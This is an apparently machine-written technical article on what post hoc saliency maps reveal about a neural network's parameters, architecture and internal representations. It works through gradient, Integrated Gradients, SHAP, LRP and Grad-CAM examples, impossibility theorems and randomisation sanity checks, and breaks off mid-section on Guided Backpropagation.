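# What saliency maps computed after training reveal about a neural network's parameters and internal structure

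## Saliency maps, parameters and internal representations: the basic notions

A saliency map scores each part of one input to a neural network, and the score should indicate how much that part affects one of the network's outputs. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and a map for the class "dog" might be bright over the dog's face and dark over the lawn. For a language model, they are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the input text. Researchers compute these maps post hoc, meaning after training and without changing the network. In the course chapter *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) says deep networks need post hoc analysis because their computations are long and hard to follow, and because their inputs are small things like pixels that mean little on their own.

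A saliency map could identify the influential pixels correctly and still leave the network's weights, the layout of its layers and its hidden activity unknown. These are different parts of the network's interior, and a map might reveal some of them and not others. Readers can easily take a map as a view of the interior in general, especially since the paper that presented the best-known gradient map is titled *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013).

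### Four things to learn about a network

In the notation of *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), a network is a function $f(x;\theta):\mathbb{R}^D\to\mathbb{R}^C$ that takes an input $x$ of $D$ numbers and returns $C$ numbers. $\theta$ stands for all the parameters that training adjusts. In a classifier, each output is the score of one class. Saliency methods use only the score of a chosen class $c$, written here as $S_c(x)$.

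The function consists of layers of units. In a standard layer, unit $j$ takes the values $a_i$ from the layer below and computes

$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i+b_j,\qquad a_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j).$$

The $w_{ji}$ are weights and $b_j$ is a bias. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result $a_j$ is the unit's activation on that input.

The classifier that Simonyan and colleagues trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes illustrates what there is to learn about a network. Its input-output function is the complete rule from images to scores, including images it has never been given. Its parameters are the weights and biases it learned in training. Its architecture is the arrangement of its layers, with convolutional layers of 64 or 256 filters each followed by fully connected layers of 4,096 and 1,000 units. A convolutional layer slides each small filter across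 the image and records the responses in a grid, called the filter's feature map. The network's internal representation at a given layer is the information that the activations there carry about the image and the form in which they carry it, for instance whether some unit becomes active whenever there is fur.

These can come apart even in a very small network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a pair of networks with two inputs and two hidden units:

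$$A(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-1\big)$$
$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Networks A and B have the same architecture and weights. They differ only in that a bias of −1 is on the output unit in A and on the first hidden unit in B. If $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output zero. If $x_1$ is 1 or more, the sum inside the outer ReLU is $x_1-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ in both. So B is a functional copy of A, meaning it gives the same output on every input. But on the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are 3 and 1 in A, and 2 and 1 in B.

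### The input gradient

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the class score with respect to each input coordinate:

$$\nabla_x S_c(x)=\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1},\ldots,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_D}\right).$$

Each entry is the rate at which the score changes with one input coordinate while the parameters stay fixed. One backpropagation pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, computes all the entries.

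Simonyan and colleagues motivated the gradient saliency map with a linear model, $S_c(x)=w^\top x+b$, whose gradient equals $w$ at every input. The large entries of $w$ mark the influential pixels. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient is the slope of that approximation. The linear case probably also explains why people expect saliency maps to expose parameters, since the map there is the weight vector and only $b$ is missing. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, note that the map no longer equals the weight vector when the score is a nonlinear function of the input.

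The gradient has a known weakness as a measure of importance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output.

### The other common methods

Gradient times input, one of the methods that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compare in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, multiplies each derivative by the value of its coordinate, so that the score resembles a contribution more than a sensitivity:

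$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$. In the flat example above, with baseline 0, the result is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which is the full change in output.

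SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) in the paper of the same name, averages the maps of $n$ copies of the input after adding random noise to each:

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x S_c(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. If $r$ is the signal that reaches a ReLU from above and $z$ was the ReLU's input on the forward pass, the method sends down

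$$r\cdot\mathbf 1[z>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[r>0],$$

so it drops the signal where the unit was inactive, as an ordinary gradient does, and also wherever the signal is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, acknowledges that the result is not a true gradient.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score as the "relevance" of the output unit and shares it out downwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, unit $i$ receives

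$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_i w_{ki}}{\sum_h a_h w_{kh}}\,R_k,$$

where $k$ runs over the units in the layer above and $h$ over the units that feed $k$.

Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. It weights each feature map $A^m$ by the average gradient of the class score over that map's $Z$ positions, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m\alpha_m A^m\Big),\qquad \alpha_m=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^m_{uv}}.$$

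The remaining methods alter the input and watch the output. The plainest is occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls; *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it early on. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), removes random subsets of the input's parts and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear with few nonzero coefficients, to the resulting scores:

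$$\min_g\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(S_c(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $z'$ lists which parts remain in the altered input $z$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give part $i$ its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the $M$ parts could be revealed:

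$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known.

### Who computes a map and who sees it

Query access lets a person submit inputs of their choice and see only the resulting outputs or explanations. White-box access also lets them see the weights and activations. The methods differ in which kind of access they require.

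| Method | What the computation takes from the network | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | Derivatives of the output with respect to the input | White-box in practice; output queries can approximate them |
| Guided Backpropagation | Weights, and which ReLUs are active | White-box |
| LRP | Weights and activations | White-box |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps of one layer and the gradients there | White-box |
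| Occlusion, LIME | Outputs on altered inputs | Query |
| SHAP | Outputs only (Kernel SHAP), or the layers as well (Deep SHAP) | Query or white-box |

For the first row, anyone who can read precise scores can estimate a partial derivative by nudging one coordinate and dividing the change in score by the size of the nudge. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 nudges, which is slow but possible. This works because the input gradient depends only on the input-output function, and backpropagation is only a fast way to compute it. Networks A and B therefore have the same input gradient at (3, 1), namely (1, −1), and the same Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, (1.5, −0.5).

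LRP can score the two networks differently. Bach and colleagues' basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, so the scores depend on where the bias is placed even though the outputs do not. Sundararajan and colleagues use the pair as a counterexample to LRP, while the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists LRP's standard rules as giving equal scores to functionally equal networks. For this pair, at least, the treatment of biases explains the apparent disagreement. Ancona and colleagues analyse a version of LRP that includes the bias in the denominator, and it gives both networks (3, −1). These scores equal gradient times input, and Ancona and colleagues prove that this equality holds for ReLU networks in general.

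The person who computes a map is often not the person who looks at it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and suggest that retina specialists could use the maps to decide borderline cases. Computing such a map involves every weight that feeds the grade, but the specialist sees only a retina photograph with some pixels tinted green or red. Even if the hospital's software returns a map for every photograph, the specialist has only query access to the network, although making each map required white-box access.

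A saliency map also contains far fewer numbers than the network has parameters. The ImageNet network in *Striving for Simplicity* was small for its time, with just under ten million parameters, but a map with one score per pixel of its 224-by-224 input has only 50,176 numbers.

### What reaches the viewer: pixels and tokens

A displayed saliency map usually contains less information than the computation produced. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and so does its gradient. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest of the three magnitudes, which discards the sign and the colour channel. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest this may be because the sign depends on context, with a negative gradient for a dark ball on a bright background and a positive one for a white ball on a dark background. They also cap roughly the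 top one per cent of values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for the networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016), which software stretches to the size of the image. LIME scores whole patches of similar pixels.

Text needs an extra step because a token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and cannot be changed by a tiny amount. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient is taken with respect to those numbers. The output is typically the score of one particular next token. To get a single score per input token, practitioners take either the length of its gradient vector or the dot product of that vector with the embedding. Only the dot product, which is gradient times input summed over the coordinates, can be negative and so mark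 a token as counting against the output. Because the embeddings are also parameters, such a map begins one step inside the network.

A saliency map for text can be shown as a sentence with coloured words. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding as the baseline to examine a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The phrase "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as it should. The name "charles" counted towards yes/no, which looks like an accident of the training data.

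### Dependence, disclosure and display

A saliency map depends on a network's parameters if changing them changes the map. Maps reveal a parameter, or a fact about the architecture, if someone can work it out from them. A map can depend on a parameter without revealing it. For example, the sum of two numbers depends on both, but neither can be worked out from the sum alone. How much is revealed also varies with the number of maps and the choice of inputs. One map might be consistent with many values of a weight, while a thousand maps on well-chosen inputs determine it.

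Three claims about saliency maps then need separate tests:

- A saliency map depends on the network's parameters, so that a network with different weights would produce a different map.
- Many saliency maps together disclose the parameters, or at least the architecture.
- A saliency map displays what the network represents internally.

A map that reveals a parameter must depend on it, but a map can depend on a parameter without revealing it. Whether maps reveal internal representations is a separate question. Someone who had recovered all the weights and the architecture could calculate any activation, but that would not show that the map itself had displayed it. Bau treats the sensitivity of outputs to inputs and the interpretation of interior neurons as two different problems. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* addressed them with separate techniques, using occlusion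 to find the parts of a scene that matter to the classifier and a visualisation method to find what excites individual feature maps inside it.

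## What a single saliency map contains

A saliency map comes closest to exposing a network's parameters when the network is linear, $S(x)=w^\top x+b$, because the input gradient is then the weight vector $w$. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single gradient is enough to learn a linear model without a bias. With the score at that input, one can also compute the bias, $b=S(x)-w^\top x$.

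A hidden layer breaks this, even before any ReLU comes in. Suppose the score is $S(x)=v^\top Wx$, where $W$ contains the weights into the hidden units and $v$ the weights out of them. The gradient is now the product $v^\top W$, and different factors can have the same product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

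The network on the left has two hidden units and the one on the right has one. Nobody who sees only (2, 0) can tell which network produced it.

### The input gradient of a ReLU network

Take a network with $L$ hidden layers. Layer $l$ has weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ and biases $b^{(l)}$, and the output weights are $v$. On a particular input $x$, a diagonal matrix $D^{(l)}$ can stand in for the ReLUs, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one:

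$$z^{(l)}=W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)},\qquad a^{(l)}=D^{(l)}z^{(l)},\qquad a^{(0)}=x.$$

A small enough change in $x$ leaves every $D^{(l)}$ as it was, unless some unit is exactly at its threshold. Near $x$ the network is therefore a chain of matrix multiplications plus constants, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x S(x)^\top=v^\top D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}.$$

The output bias has vanished. The hidden biases have no term of their own and matter only through which units are active.

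Adding ReLUs to the two linear networks above gives an example that is small enough to check by hand:

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad G(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1).$$

| Input | Network | Hidden activations | Output | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | F | 3 and 1 | 4 | (2, 0) |
| (2, 1) | G | 2 | 4 | (2, 0) |
| (1, 2) | F | 3 and 0 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 2) | G | 1 | 2 | (2, 0) |

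At (2, 1) both of F's hidden units are active, and the gradient is $(1,1)+(1,-1)=(2,0)$, the same as G's. F has this gradient wherever $x_1$ exceeds $|x_2|$, because F is then $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$. At (1, 2) F's second unit is inactive, so the gradient is the first unit's weights, $(1,1)$.

Multiplying out the matrices shows where the separate weights go. The entry for input coordinate $i$ is

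$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{j_1,\ldots,j_L}W^{(1)}_{j_1 i}\,W^{(2)}_{j_2 j_1}\cdots W^{(L)}_{j_L j_{L-1}}\,v_{j_L}\;\mathbf 1[\text{units } j_1,\ldots,j_L \text{ are all active}].$$

Each term belongs to one path from the input coordinate to the output, through one unit per layer. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) states as a lemma that the derivative is the sum of the weights of all active paths, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. Information is therefore lost when the weights along each path are multiplied together, and again when the products are added.

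The sums have many terms. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) gives the number of paths in a network with $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of $h$ units as $d\,h^L$. A small digit classifier with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 100 units has 98,500 weights and 784 million paths, counting only one output and no biases. Each number in the saliency map for that output is a sum over up to a million of these paths.

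Terms in these sums can cancel. At (2, 1), F has two paths from $x_2$, with weights 1 and −1, so the map's entry for $x_2$ is zero. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) give an example of the same cancellation in a network with two hidden layers in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*. On the input (1, 4), one active path contributes $-x_1+x_2$ to the score and another contributes $-x_1-x_2+4$. Raising $x_2$ increases the first contribution and decreases the second by the same amount, so the gradient is (−2, 0). They address this by computing a separate linear model for a chosen set of paths. This requires access to the hidden units because the combined map doesn't contain the separate contributions.

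### Why one map is limited to input attribution

Input attribution states how much each input coordinate affects the output. The argument that a single saliency map can support only input attribution has three premises: the map has one number per input coordinate, it is local, and it leaves out the intermediate variables.

A saliency map has one number per input coordinate by definition. Both Nielsen and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey define attributions this way. A network with $d$ inputs, one layer of $h$ hidden units and no biases has $dh+h$ weights, as Milli and colleagues note, but its gradient at one input has only $d$ numbers. With 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, the network has 78,500 weights and the gradient has 784 numbers. Hidden units can be rescaled without changing the output, but this makes only $h$ of the weights redundant.

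Counting alone is slightly loose, because a shortage of numbers does not show which weights remain open. The example makes it concrete. Consider the family

$$F_t(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+t\,x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-t\,x_2).$$

For every $t$ between −2 and 2, both units are active at (2, 1), the output is 4, and the gradient is (2, 0). Setting $t=1$ gives F and $t=0$ gives G, so the map at (2, 1) is the same for F, G and every network between them.

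Whether a single map has enough information to identify the network also depends on what the viewer already knows. If the viewer knows the model is linear, $d$ numbers are enough to determine its weights. Someone who knew that a network was either F or G could tell which it was from one gradient at (1, 2), although the output there would work just as well, since F and G give 3 and 2.

The gradient is local, meaning that it depends only on the network's behaviour arbitrarily close to the input. In a ReLU network, it is constant across each linear region, a set of inputs on which the same units are active. F has four such regions, with gradients (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). A map computed in one region does not show the gradients in the other three.

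*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps* (Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig, 2021) shows that gradients a short distance from an image can support a different reading from the gradient at the image itself. Given a photograph of two dogs, a real classifier assigned 99.98% to "English springer" and 0.01% to "Border collie". Ordinary gradient maps for the two classes highlighted both dogs about equally. The researchers then repeatedly blurred the less salient pixels, moved the others along the gradient and recomputed the gradient on the altered image. The resulting map for "English springer" highlighted the front dog, and the one for "Border collie" highlighted the dog behind. This is one of a handful of examples.

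The chain rule sums over the intermediate variables, which are the hidden activations. LRP and Grad-CAM also use activations in the computation but sum over units before returning a map. This matters most for internal representations. At (2, 1), F's hidden activations are 3 and 1, and half their difference is $x_2$. G's only activation is 2, which does not determine $x_2$. So F's hidden layer carries information about $x_2$ and G's does not, yet both maps have a zero for $x_2$. A zero can mean that the network ignores a coordinate, or that it represents the coordinate internally and the effects on the output cancel.

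The conclusion follows for the plain gradient, subject to the qualification about prior knowledge. The locality premise is the most open to dispute, because some popular methods evaluate the network far from the input.

### What display removes

The raw gradient contains $d$ numbers. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest magnitude at each pixel, which leaves a third as many numbers for a colour image. Rosenzweig and colleagues instead took the Euclidean length over the colour channels. A pixel whose channel derivatives are 3, −4 and 0 scores 4 under the first rule and 5 under the second. Simonyan and colleagues also produced each single map by averaging ten maps, computed from cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

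Saliency maps that show the absolute values of gradients can be identical for two networks that respond to an input in opposite directions. At (1, 2), the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ has gradient (−1, 1) and F has gradient (1, 1), so both maps are (1, 1), even though increasing $x_1$ lowers the first network's output and raises F's.

Normalisation then removes the scale. It usually rescales the values linearly to lie between 0 and 1, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) describe for their own maps in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. A network that computes five times F then gives the same picture as F. Even for a linear model, a displayed map gives at best the relative sizes of the weights, without their signs.

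### Integrated Gradients and SHAP look further afield

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both use the network's behaviour away from the input, so they might reveal more about the network than local methods do.

The example partly supports this. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (4, 0) for both F and G at (2, 1), because the whole line from the origin lies in the region where they agree. With a baseline of (0, 2), the line starts outside that region, and the result is (8/3, −2/3) for F and (4, 0) for G. SHAP distinguishes them even when it replaces missing coordinates with zero. F then outputs 4 with $x_1$ alone, 1 with $x_2$ alone and 4 with both. Averaging over the two orders of adding the coordinates gives (3.5, 0.5) for F and (4, 0) for G.

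So the locality premise fails for these methods. The limit on the count of numbers still applies to them, however, and the wider reach has a cost. Consider a third network:

$$H(x)=1.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

H outputs 4 at (2, 1), and its SHAP values are (3.5, 0.5), exactly those of F. But near that input H rises with $x_2$, while F does not change with $x_2$. The plain gradients, (1.75, 0.5) for H and (2, 0) for F, would have distinguished them. SHAP uses each function's behaviour away from the input, which lets it distinguish F from G but also causes it to miss the local difference between F and H.

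Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. They call a map complete if the map and the input together determine the network's output (or its difference from the output at a baseline), and weakly dependent on the input if the map stays the same throughout a linear region. No saliency map can have both properties for piecewise-linear functions in general. The reason is again that a map has too few numbers. It has only $D$, while the function has $D+1$ parameters on each region ($D$ slopes and a constant).

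Their example is a function equal to $x_1+3x_2$ when both coordinates are at most 1 and to $3x_1+x_2$ when both exceed 1. From a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (10, 6) at (4, 4) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). It ranks $x_1$ higher at the first point and $x_2$ higher at the second, although the function is $3x_1+x_2$ at both points and $x_1$ has the larger coefficient. The function jumps to zero everywhere else, which a ReLU network cannot do, but the jump does not affect the calculation.

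### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) frames the problem as a hypothesis test. A user sees the attribution for one input and uses it to decide between two hypotheses about how the network behaves near that input, for example that the output rises with feature $j$ or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the network that makes it lowest. Any strategy that ignores the attribution, such as tossing a coin (0.5 for each), gives a specificity and sensitivity that sum to exactly 1.

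The main theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete here means that the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over a baseline distribution. Linear means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.
- Feature $j$ can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline distribution has some weight outside the neighbourhood in question.
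- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each local behaviour that the user wants to tell apart, it contains every model that behaves that way near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition for piecewise-linear behaviour.

Under these conditions, specificity plus sensitivity is at most 1, so no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof relies on the stronger fact that, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

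One input feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare

$$p(t)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t),\qquad q(t)=5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1).$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 4 at the input, so every complete method must assign both a score of 4. Yet at $t=2$ the first has slope 2 and the second has slope $-1$. Completeness ties the score to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, but does not constrain the slope at the input.

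The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, while complete and linear methods have no guarantee on this task. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That is looser than the theorem, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both requirements, completeness and linearity, but the inference from their scores to the network's behaviour fails.

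The theorem is also about behaviour, but it implies that a SHAP map cannot determine the network's weights. Anyone who could work out the weights from the map could calculate how the network behaves near the input, and by the theorem the map alone does not determine that behaviour.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the worst-case theorem matters in practice. For the simple models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope at $x=1$ between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and computed maps for 20 test examples per network. They tested how well the maps predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, for changes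 of up to 10% of the feature's range.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks there were nearly linear. On the three image datasets, every method performed about as well as guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they did not measure how well a map identifies whole regions.

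Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose querying the network directly many times near the input. They calculate that, for ten features and a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations would detect sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Replies and later results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that failure on complicated functions is not very surprising. It proves that ordinary attributions fail even on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. It also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for giving no clear way forward, which seems unfair given their result on repeated queries. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear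 (carry nearly the same information). The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that rank the features differently, so it is less relevant to what a map reveals about a particular network.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the axioms are the problem. They show that any method that is complete and linear, and that gives a zero score to features that never affect the output, must return the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes in the model cause only small changes in the scores, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature, so all these methods return almost the same map for nearly linear models. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, whose counterexamples bend sharply between the baseline and the input, making the bound too weak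 to help. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose dropping completeness and keeping linearity, but their attributions still have one number per feature.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general treatment. It starts from the set of functions that a user considers possible and keeps those that match the network's output at the input being explained. An explanation is informative if learning it further restricts the predictions that the remaining functions could make on some random sample of other inputs. By this standard, the gradient is completely uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the size of the gradient is bounded. This is because one can alter a function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input to give it any permitted gradient there without changing its values at the sampled points. SHAP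 is also completely uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. These results hold for any finite number of explanations.

This is consistent with the gradient's success in Bilodeau and colleagues' analysis, which was for sufficiently small changes. How small they must be depends on how quickly the gradient can vary. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative once the function class limits both the gradient's size and how quickly it can vary, and that SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth. For linear functions, the gradient and the output determine the whole function, as described at the start of this section.

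They suggest supplementing explanations with facts about the function's complexity or local stability. In the worked example, the useful fact would be that the gradient is the same as at (2, 1) wherever $x_1$ exceeds $|x_2|$. That fact and the output of 4 would determine the network's output on a quarter of the plane, though F and G would both still fit.

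## Whether saliency maps depend on the parameters at all

A saliency map can reveal something about a network's parameters only if it depends on them. The input gradient of a linear model clearly does. For deep networks, this dependence needed testing because researchers had often favoured methods for how their maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the tests that most later work builds on or disputes.

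### The randomisation tests of 2018

In their parameter test, the researchers compute a map for a trained network, replace weights with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image. In the cascading version, they randomise the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as trained. They ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and on small convolutional and fully connected networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

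They compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. The fourth compares edge directions in each part of the two maps.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values with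 the original map stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A viewer would think little had changed, although different pixels now counted for and against the class.

The verdicts also depended on how similarity was measured. After the weights of Inception were randomized, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals by SSIM as Guided Backpropagation's did, yet Grad-CAM passed the test and Guided Backpropagation failed.

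In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the Integrated Gradients map of the network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

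Guided Backpropagation maps are insensitive only to a network's later layers. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that the maps did not change however much of the network they randomised. That part of their result was wrong because a bug in the code kept the maps identical when the early layers changed, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*.

### Why untrained networks give edge-like maps

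Many of these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a very small network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{p,q\in\{-1,0,1\}}w_{pq}\,a_{i+p,\,j+q},$$

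where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area they are all active or all inactive, so the map is flat there. At an edge the pattern of activity changes, and so does the map.

A filter computes three times each pixel minus twice the pixel to its left, on a row of pixels with brightness values 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1. Its response is positive everywhere except at the fourth pixel, where it is $3\times1-2\times5=-7$. If negative responses are set to zero and the responses are then summed, the gradients of the sum at pixels two to five are 1, 3, −2 and 1. With filter weights of 4 and −3 instead, the gradients are 1, 4, −3 and 1. The gradient values depend on the weights, but both maps mark the edge between the third and fourth pixels.

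The edges in the map come from the image and the convolutional architecture. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a map that does not depend on the trained weights might still be informative about the architecture, though this would be useful only for tasks that require knowing about the architecture alone.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients use the image more directly, by multiplying by it. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 4 and 3. If the gradient is (2, −1, 1, −2), the product is (0, 0, 4, −6). If random weights change the gradient to (1, 3, −2, 1), the product is (0, 0, −8, 3). The last two scores change sign, but the black background pixels still score zero and the nonzero scores still fall on the object. This accounts for the mixed result above, because absolute values preserve the object's outline, while the change shows up in the signed ranks.

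In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication. On an Inception network, the maps without it looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the maps with it. The multiplication made little difference for text. In the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the median similarity to the original map after randomisation was close to zero with or without the multiplication. Embeddings have no visible outline for the multiplication to preserve, and summing over their coordinates to get one score per token lets positive and negative values cancel.

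### Why Guided Backpropagation returns the image

Guided Backpropagation does not multiply the gradient by the input, yet its maps look even more like the input than those of methods that do. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method approximately reconstructs the input image when the network's weights are random.

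Their network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs and then a fully connected output layer, and all weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Consider one patch $y$ of the image. Let $w_i$ be the filters and $v_i$ the weights from their units at that patch to the chosen class score. Up to scale, the two methods send back to the patch

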